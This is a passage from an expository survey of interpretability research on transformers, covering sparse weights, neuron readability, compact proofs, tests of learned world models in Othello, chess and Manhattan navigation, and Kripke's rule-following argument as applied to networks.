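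Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight has a simple role. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed across a large body of text. A language model examined those places and wrote a short program to predict when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The researchers then switched the weight back on only where the program predicted that it matters, and afterwards only where the program predicted that it doesn't.

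Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. Restoring the weight only in the places its description predicts leaves the loss 0.002 too high, so the description recovers 80% of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places leaves the loss 0.009 too high, so those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its description applies to no more than half of the text, a limit that is needed because the description "always" would otherwise get a perfect score for every weight.

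In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, only 0.4% of the sampled weights passed reliably on new text. In a second ordinary model, trained on simple stories, 1.5% did. The test is also fairly lenient, since it checks only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Training with most weights at zero

One response is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one piece of information over many places.

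For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same training loss. In the simplest task, the network has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

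A circuit for nested lists shows how such a translation can help predict a network's mistakes. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets instead of one. The network averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding text and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This differs from the real rule because the average also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among ten items give an average of 0.2, but among a hundred items they give 0.02, less than a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the network would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Ordinary networks of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

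Sparse networks also do better on the test for single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in a network from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in a sparse version of the network trained on simple stories. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%. Even in networks designed to be readable, most of the nonzero weights have no short description of this kind.

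The main drawback of sparse networks is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to ever match the best models, so they have begun training sparse networks alongside ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other type. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

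### Splitting ordinary weights into components

Another approach leaves the network as it is and looks for better units than single weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed that a network's mechanisms are parts of its weights that add up to the whole, each used on only some inputs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) criticised the first method's way of estimating which parts matter as unreliable, and introduced a replacement. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to all of a small language model with 67 million weights in four layers.

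They write each table of weights $W$ as a sum of simple components plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Component $c$ takes the dot product of the activations $h$ with $v_c$, multiplies $u_c$ by the result, and adds this to the output. The components are trained so that each prediction needs as few of them as possible.

Those requirements alone would allow someone to invent a separate component for every training example, choose it to reproduce the network's output on that example, and count all the other components as unneeded there. The result would be an enormous lookup table unrelated to how the network works. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the prediction stay the same when the unneeded components are removed in any combination, fully or partly. The invented components would fail this test because leaving some of the others switched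 on would disturb the output. During training, a search procedure looks for the combinations that change the prediction most.

The result has about 10,000 active components, and an average of 205 are needed at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to certain forms of "to be" and combines with another to detect phrases such as "it is". The researchers could also change how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single component by hand.

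| What stays in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 |
| All components, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Needed components, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Only components rated above 0.5 for importance | 3.02 |

The original model had already reached the shortest description's loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, on the way to 2.71. Much of what it learned in the other 92% is therefore missing from that description. The components also don't fully meet the requirement about removal. Removing supposedly unnecessary components changed the predictions moderately when a short search chose a harmful combination, and drastically when the search was 16 times as long. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have traced how information flows between components but have not explained what happens when several of them feed into a neuron's nonlinear function.

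### Are neurons readable after all?

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that many researchers had adopted instead. By contrast, the grammar circuits that Marks and colleagues found in 2024 needed far more neurons than dictionary features.

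In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, and he now thinks it was mostly wrong. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Jobs that look unrelated often turn out to have developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

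*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests from the same company. In a model with 35 billion weights, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each prediction raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to predict which passages would activate the neuron. The second model was 95% accurate, but it was distinguishing those passages from random text, which is easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, they undid 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused.

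In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a model usually has to lose many neurons before it gets a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

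According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each prediction needs in 23 models, allowing the loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

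Both sides can be right, because a network made of readable neurons can still be very hard to read as a whole. For example, the decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted to Othello-GPT's neurons are short, but there are hundreds of them. The new work makes it more plausible that researchers can describe the parts of a large model, but they would still have just as many parts to describe.

### Judging an extracted rule

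An extracted rule should give the same answers as the network, including the wrong ones, so the official rules of Othello would be a slightly inaccurate description of Othello-GPT. The rule must also be much shorter than a table of all the network's answers, because such a table would match the network perfectly but explain nothing.

Even a short rule that always agrees with the network can be wrong about how the network works. "Add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more" gives the right answer for every input to the modular addition network. But it leaves out the waves, so it can't be used to predict that removing one frequency will harm the network while removing another won't. A rule that describes the mechanism should predict the effects of such interventions. Automata extracted with L\* only have to agree with the network's outputs. The same automaton for accepting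 strings with an even number of 1s could match a network that has two clusters of activations, for "even" and "odd", or one that counts all the 1s and checks the total at the end.

A plausible explanation still needs these tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even interventions can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, because the researchers had used standard statistics without correcting for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

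Researchers can also test a method for extracting rules on networks whose rules they already know. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, makes such networks by compiling programs into transformer weights, without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformers can do.

One simple program computes the fraction of items so far that are the letter x. For the sequence a, x, b, x, the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the network that Tracr builds for this program, the embeddings encode only each item's identity and position. The neurons of the first layer then write a 1 to a reserved part of the residual stream if the item is an x, and a 0 if it isn't. In the second layer, an attention head gives equal weight to the current item and all earlier ones, so its output is the average of those 1s and 0s.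 Gao and colleagues' network had learned much the same operation for counting brackets.

A researcher can run an extraction method on the compiled weights and check the answer against the original program. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a compiled network keeps each quantity in its own place and trained networks usually don't. As Singh and colleagues note, researchers also can't use a handmade network to learn how trained networks come to solve a problem.

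### Understanding as a shorter proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues measure understanding in a way that depends less on a reader's impression. They prove that small transformers reach at least a certain accuracy at outputting the largest number in a short sequence, and compare the lengths of different proofs.

One can always prove the accuracy of such a network by running it on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs, which is feasible. With ten numbers it would take more than 10¹⁸.

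A proof that uses knowledge of how the network works needs far fewer checks. The network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and its output weights favour whichever number received the most attention. The proof can therefore check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, and how strongly the output favours a number once the head has attended to it. These checks involve pairs or triples of numbers instead of whole sequences, and there are only 64³ = 262,144 triples, however long the sequence is.

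Gross and colleagues wrote 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, but they usually guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network really had. The guarantee came closer to the true figure when the proof rested on a more faithful account of the network. Because the proof has to hold for the actual weights, a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false.

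The main obstacle was the part of the weights that had no recognisable structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each of which could shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. In practice they largely cancel, and if their signs are random the total is typically around 0.1. But unless we know why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 1, which may be enough to change the answer. Such errors accumulate from one step of the computation to the next. An explanation can therefore predict a network's usual behaviour well and still be far from guaranteeing it.

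### Why a complete translation may be too long to understand

In one sense, every network already has a complete set of written rules. Its weights and the formulas for attention and neurons determine its output exactly, and a person with enough time could do the calculation by hand. But nobody could understand the rules in this form, and a translation is useful only if it is much shorter.

How much shorter a written translation can be than the network depends on what the network has learned. A few formulas could summarise the modular addition network because it handles every sum with five pairs of waves. A language model has also learned an enormous number of facts that don't follow from any general principle, such as who wrote the fourth Gospel and what the password-cracking program is called. A complete translation would have to list them all, however cleanly the network stored them.

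In Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, an average position in a text needs 205 components, each made of two vectors with a total of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers. Writing out the components behind a single prediction would therefore take between about 315,000 and 787,000 numbers. Descriptions of what the components do are much shorter, but they leave out how the components interact. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a short list of the weights in use is not the same as a short account of the computation, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a component is.

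Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, perhaps too large to understand without automated help. They also accept that such models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". One of their proposals is to train a sparse counterpart of a large model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

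## Whether the learned rule is the real rule

A program can play legally almost all the time without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a simplified Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that ignores earlier moves and picks a column at random plays legally in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

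Chess and Othello are stricter tests, but legal-move rates in these games have a related weakness. Researchers usually measure them on games like those in the training data, so a network can score well even if it makes mistakes in many positions that such games never reach. Vafa and colleagues prove that if a network is right about the possible next moves after every sequence, it is also right about every longer continuation. But a network that is nearly always right about the next move can still be very wrong about longer continuations.

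### Soundness and completeness

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, call a network sound if it never follows a legal sequence with an illegal move. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after the sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ is the move the network chooses, soundness means that

$$m(s)\in W(s)\quad\text{for every legal } s \text{ with } W(s)\neq\varnothing.$$

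A network is complete if it can produce every legal move. A program that always picks the first legal square in alphabetical order is sound but not complete. The random Connect Four program is complete but not sound.

A transformer's soundness depends on how one picks a move from its probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity mostly pick the most probable move. A single illegal choice disproves soundness, so Othello-GPT is not sound, because its top move is illegal in about one position in ten thousand. The definition also does not specify what a network should do after a sequence that is already illegal. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Modeling* (Mészáros et al., 2024) studies that case with prompts that break at least one of a language's rules.

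Mark Gold showed in 1967 that learning from permitted examples alone has limits. His learner sees the strings of an unknown language in an order that an opponent chooses, and never sees a forbidden string. After each string, it guesses which language on a known list is the unknown one. It succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that no learner succeeds for every language that a finite automaton can define.

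*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the proof with whole numbers. Suppose the list includes "from 0 up", "from −1 up" and so on, as well as "all whole numbers". The opponent presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". The learner has to guess this eventually, because it may be the right answer. The opponent then presents −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then presents −2, and so on. The opponent eventually presents every whole number, so the right answer is "all whole numbers", but the learner guesses wrong infinitely often.

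Kleinberg and Mullainathan then make the task easier by requiring the learner only to produce new strings that belong to the language, not to name it. They prove that one algorithm can eventually do this without error for any language on any list, even an infinite one, provided that each language is infinite. In the example, the learner can add one to the largest number it has seen. The result is always in the language, whichever language is the right one, but the learner never produces a negative number, even if the language contains some.

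*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the general algorithm keeps a chain of languages that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and takes its next string from the last language in the chain that it has reached so far. Eventually the true language is in the chain and all later ones are subsets of it, so their strings are permitted. If the algorithm instead used the first language on the list that fits the examples, it might choose one that is too large, and no permitted example would ever contradict that choice. But the subsets in the chain may be small, so the algorithm may produce only a narrow part of what is permitted.

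Balogh and Jelasity conclude from these theorems that soundness is the most one can hope to learn from examples, which is too pessimistic for board games. Gold's theorem concerns learners that must handle every language on an infinite list, even when the examples come in the least helpful order. Othello games last at most 60 moves, so there are finitely many, and random play would eventually produce them all. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss on such games would be both sound and complete. However, the positive theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make a network sound, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, and ordinary training has no such list.

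### Treating the same board alike

Vafa and colleagues use two facts about games to build tests that need only a network's predictions. The first is that if two orders of moves lead to the same Othello board with the same player to move, the same continuations are legal after both. The second is that some continuation is legal after only one of two sequences if they lead to different states of the game's smallest possible automaton, though the difference may appear only many moves later.

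The first test, called compression, uses two different games that reach the same board. It samples 30 continuations of the first game from the network, using only moves to which the network gives a probability of at least 1%. If the network gives any of these moves less than 1% when the same continuation follows the second game, the pair scores zero.

The second test, called distinction, uses continuations that are possible after only one of two different boards. Recall is the share of these real differences that also appear in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of the predicted differences that are real. The random Connect Four program has a recall of zero because its predictions are the same for every board.

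Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two networks also played whole games in which their move was sometimes replaced with another legal one. Without replacements, both networks played only legal games. When each move had a 1% chance of replacement, the championship network completed 66% of its games legally, and at 10% it completed 5%. The network trained on random games completed at least 97% of its games legally with random replacements, even when these made up half the moves.

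The championship network's compression score of zero probably understates its grasp of the rules. The order of moves can reveal how strong the players are, as in Karvonen's chess network, so a network that predicts moves well should sometimes make different predictions for the same board. A legal move can then fall below 1% after one order but not after another. The games with replaced moves are better evidence of flaws in the network's grasp of the rules, because it made illegal moves in them.

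### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route lists an origin, a destination, and then directions such as "north" or "southeast". The rule is that a street must lead in the chosen direction from the current intersection. The networks never receive the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

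One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that were legal when each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Legal routes with detours |
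|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route in 97% of new cases but handled detours very poorly. Even the network trained on random walks passed only half of the compression tests, and the share of its routes that were legal fell to 74% when three quarters of its turns were replaced.

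The researchers then tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They started with the real map and added a street only when they could not explain a route without it. The random-walk network's map included flyovers across other streets and streets that ran in a different direction from their labels. When the researchers instead used correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips by a model with the right map.

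The compression scores depend heavily on the choice of a 1% threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk network scored 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.99 with one in a million. But at the lowest threshold its distinction recall was only 0.11, so no threshold gave the network high scores on both tests.

Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (2025), avoid this sharp cut-off by comparing probabilities directly. With a 1% threshold, a move that goes from 1.1% to 0.9% counts as a failure, while one that goes from 60% to 2% doesn't. In their definition, a model $(\epsilon,\delta)$-matches an automaton if two conditions hold:

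- After any two sequences that lead to the same state, the model's predictions differ by at most $\epsilon$.
- After sequences that lead to different states, the probability it gives to the continuations that separate those states differs by at least $\delta$.

A good match has a small $\epsilon$ and a large $\delta$. Both numbers are necessary, because the random Connect Four program has a perfect $\epsilon$ of zero but also a $\delta$ of zero. Expert games are still a problem for this measure, because a network that correctly predicts different moves from strong and weak players could have a large $\epsilon$ without breaking a rule.

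### An opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity test soundness by searching for legal games in which a network makes an error. They trained 24 chess networks of 86 million weights each, using six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets are random legal games. The other three are high-quality games from the Millionbase database, games Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and human games from Lichess.

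The first objective is the usual one, predicting the next item in the record. The second trains the network to give equal probability to all legal options, first for the starting square and then for the ending square. The other two each add a linear board probe to one of these objectives and train it together with the network.

The 12 networks with the three largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in new games of the kind each had trained on. The eight with the two smallest training sets did so 94.65% to 96.71% of the time.

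The researchers then had each network play Black from 1,000 positions, each reached by the first ten moves of a training game. For each legal move White could make, White's program ran the network on the resulting sequence and found the highest probability it gave to any illegal reply. White played the move that made this probability highest, and succeeded if the network made an illegal move or declared the game over too soon.

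The table shows how often the networks failed against a variant of this opponent that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the highest.

| Training games | Legal moves, next-move objective | Failed against random play | Failed against hostile opponent | Legal moves, all-legal-moves objective | Failed against hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% | 95.39% | 100% |
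| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% | 96.71% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

None of the networks is sound. The network with the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, failed in 95% of games. At an error rate of 0.15% per move, the Lichess network with the next-move objective would make a mistake in about 6% of games with 40 replies, but it made one in 48%. The opponent therefore finds positions where the network is much less reliable than usual.

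Some of these failures matter less than others. The original version of the opponent beat the next-move network trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time. In about half of the games, it won by getting the network to declare the game over when it wasn't. That breaks the rules of chess, but it is a different mistake from moving a piece illegally. In the Lichess data, 70% of games stop early, mostly because a player resigns, so a network trained on these games that predicts an early end may just be imitating its training data.

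Game length is a bigger problem. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks, especially those with the all-legal-moves objective, became extremely unreliable after that. The network with the 99.98% rate failed in 91% of games even against random play. The paper attributes only 15% to illegal moves and 2% to false endings, so most of the other failures probably happened after move 150.

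Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden decline as a sign that the networks lack a representation of the board that is independent of game length. A simpler explanation is that these networks add a learned vector for each place in the sequence, and training never taught them useful vectors for places beyond the longest game. Such vectors could disturb the calculation even if the network represented the board well. The researchers also trained 24 networks with the LLaMA design, which encodes places differently. Some of these made legal moves beyond 150, although they were also biased towards that length and were less sound overall.

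Long games don't explain all the failures. Against the original opponent, the next-move network trained on 10 million random games lasted an average of only 52 moves after the opening, well within the game lengths it was trained on.

### Random games and expert games

Vafa and colleagues got better results by training on random games. Balogh and Jelasity's networks, when trained with the next-move objective, failed less often if they had trained on many games between capable players. These findings are compatible because Vafa and colleagues check whether the network gives a reasonable probability to every legal move, which training on random games teaches directly, whereas Balogh and Jelasity check only whether the most probable move is legal.

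Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. A network trained on random games gives each about 3%, so an illegal move with 4% would rank first. A network trained on human games might give its top move 40%, and the same illegal move would then not rank first. This explanation fits the results with the all-legal-moves objective, which trains the network to spread the probability over all legal moves. With the same Lichess games, that objective roughly doubled the failure rate, though failures in very long games account for part of the increase.

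Balogh and Jelasity suggest another reason: a network that plays good moves tends to steer the game back towards familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with random legal moves instead of moves from the training data. The table shows the failure rate of the Lichess network with the next-move objective against random play and against the original hostile opponent.

| Opening | Random play | Hostile opponent |
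|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The random openings are also longer than the familiar one, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause. But length alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, because the same network chose legal moves 99.85% of the time in complete human games, which average 70 moves. The network appeared to follow the rules largely when games were similar to those it was trained on.

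The kind of training also affects which mistakes the networks make. Those trained on random games or with the all-legal-moves objective made most of their errors when moving the king, while next-move networks trained on many games by capable players made most of theirs when moving pawns. When the opponent tried to provoke illegal replies, a larger share of the errors came from breaking the rules for how pieces move rather than from trying to move a piece that wasn't there.

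### Do chess networks use the board that a probe finds?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe finds plays no causal part in predicting moves. This seems to contradict the successful board edits by Nanda and colleagues in Othello-GPT and by Karvonen in a chess network.

The paper gives several reasons for its conclusion. Training the probe together with the network made the probe almost perfect on the larger datasets but hardly made the network sounder. A third kind of opponent, which chose moves to maximise the probe's errors, raised those errors but was poor at provoking illegal moves. Of the illegal moves it did provoke from the Lichess next-move network, only 19% would have been legal on the board that the probe found. In most cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the illegal move, but the network made the move anyway.

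The researchers also compared $g_B$, the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to the last layer's activation vector $x$, with $g_N$, the gradient of the loss on the next item with respect to $x$. The two gradients were nearly at right angles in all 24 networks, with average cosine similarities between 0 and 0.034, so improving the board and improving the prediction did not require similar changes to $x$.

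This tells us little about earlier layers. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to an earlier vector $h$ are $J^{\top}g_B$ and $J^{\top}g_N$, where $J$ describes how small changes in $h$ affect $x$. Their dot product is

$$g_B^{\top}JJ^{\top}g_N,$$

which can be large even if $g_B^{\top}g_N=0$. For example, suppose the last layer receives a single number $h$ and copies it to two places, one for the probe and one for predicting the move. The gradients at the last layer are at right angles because they involve different places. But at the earlier layer, they both involve $h$, so they lie along the same line, and changing $h$ changes both the probe's answer and the move.

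Even a network that works out every move from the board might not use a copy of the board in its last layer. Only a rescaling step and one table of weights follow that layer. They can add up facts about separate squares but can't check combinations, such as whether there is a bishop on c1 and the path to g5 is empty, so the network must check those earlier. Karvonen's probes were also most accurate before the last layer, and Li and colleagues began their Othello edits well before it.

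Balogh and Jelasity's results therefore show that a network can make illegal moves even when a probe on its last layer reads the board well, but they do not refute the earlier interventions. Editing the middle layers of their networks, or choosing White's moves to mislead a probe on those layers, would test the causal claim more directly. They also found that the probe's board is often right when the move is illegal, so the fault may lie in the step from the board to the move. If a chess network checks legality with many separate neurons, as Othello-GPT does, a missing or weak check could cause this kind of error.

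### A second look at the Manhattan network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network. At layer 18 of 48, they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. For 99.4% of intersections, the vector representing the intersection also determined exactly which turns are legal there.

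The streets were harder to recover. The researchers added the vector for an intersection to the activations, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The network also uses the map. When the researchers changed its represented position to an intersection next to the destination, it made the turn that would lead to the destination from there. It did so in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. This is a lenient standard, but the result still shows that the representation affects the route.

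The network's mistakes come mainly from misidentifying its position on this map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger. This happens most after many turns when the destination is still far away, which is very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues divide the failures into four main types. Removing this interference from the activations reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type.

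Many such slips don't lower the legal-move rate. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, so when the network confuses two intersections, its next turn is often legal at both. It can then use its record of recent positions to recover its correct position.

This work changes how we should interpret the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. They could read the correct intersection from the network after both routes in every pair, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the initial routes, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

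Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer that the network had not recovered the street map, but they were right that it is unreliable, since it made an illegal turn in 8.5% of rides between randomly chosen places. The detailed evidence for an accurate map comes from the network trained on random walks, so it does not overturn the much worse results of the two networks trained on shortest routes.

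### Tracking the exact chess position

In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) test position tracking separately from move choice. They train networks on 10 million human games to report the complete position after every move, including whose turn it is, castling rights and the move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 parts are right.

Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks are trained to output the correct position, so their results show how well a design can learn to track the game, not whether it would learn to do so by predicting moves. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, and the recurrent networks did much better both at about 3 million weights and at about 8 million.

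On human games, the results improved little beyond about 18 million weights. On random games, the designs' results still differed at the largest size, about 43 million weights, even when the researchers cut the random games to the same lengths as the human ones. This supports Balogh and Jelasity's warning about familiar positions and avoids a weakness in their comparison, because the unfamiliar games here are not longer than the familiar ones.

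## Whether a network that obeys a rule knows it

Every test of whether a network follows a rule uses a limited number of cases, even when it includes hostile opponents or strange openings. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a limited number of cases can never determine which rule someone is following. He was writing about people, but the same doubt arises about networks, whose weights we can also inspect.

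### Plus and quus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the argument as follows. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic replies that this person has always used the word "plus" for a different function, quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

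Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, and if "plus" meant quus, the right answer is 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but asks which fact about the person makes it false. Pointing to a general instruction the person once learned, such as how to carry a 1, doesn't help, because the sceptic can give the instruction an equally strange meaning.

A network trained on all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56 is in a similar position, since plus and quus would produce identical training data. But we can run the network on 68 and 57. Its weights already determine the answer, much as the structure of a glass determines that it will break if dropped. Philosophers call facts of this kind dispositions. A widely discussed reply to Kripke is that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum.

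Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass that will never leave Earth is still disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, and that a person's disposition to add might likewise extend to enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian pointed out that the glass could stay as it is on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need a vastly larger brain to add such numbers.

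This objection applies to only some networks. The modular addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and anyone can run them all. A language model has a maximum input length, and extending it may require weights that training never set. Someone would have to choose those weights, and the choice would affect how the model continues the pattern. Othello-GPT can't receive a ten-by-ten board, so we couldn't determine from any possible output whether it follows the general formula for legal moves or the list of 960 lines.

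Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, he will say that 19 + 19 = 28. We want to call this wrong, but if his dispositions determine what he means, he means some other function and his answer is correct. In the same way, the network that accepted 25.net as an email address would have made no mistake, because accepting 25.net would be part of its rule.

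Jared Warren answers by counting only what a person stably does in normal conditions, such as when sober and alert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone can define "normal" in a way that rules out every quus-like meaning without assuming what the person means. Warren's condition is also hard to apply to chess networks. Some of Balogh and Jelasity's networks rarely broke the rules in ordinary games but often did against a hostile opponent. Such games are unusual, but the rules of chess still apply to them.

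The remaining objection is that dispositions concern what someone will do, whereas a rule determines what they should do. From a complete inspection of a network's weights, we could learn how it will answer 68 + 57, but not that the answer ought to be 125.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, relies on other people. We say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with ours often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre. On this view, White's move to D3 in the sample Othello game is a mistake because of how people play Othello, and nothing in Othello-GPT could make it one. Critics object that this solution assumes there are facts about whether someone's answers comply with a norm, which the sceptic denied.

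It is unclear whether networks take part in such a practice. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, argue that a speaker answers to people who keep correcting him, while a model is only tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models are plausibly subject to people's assessment, both in training and in use. The answer seems to depend on the network. Chatbot developers can retrain their models when users report errors, but nobody corrects Othello-GPT after its training ends.

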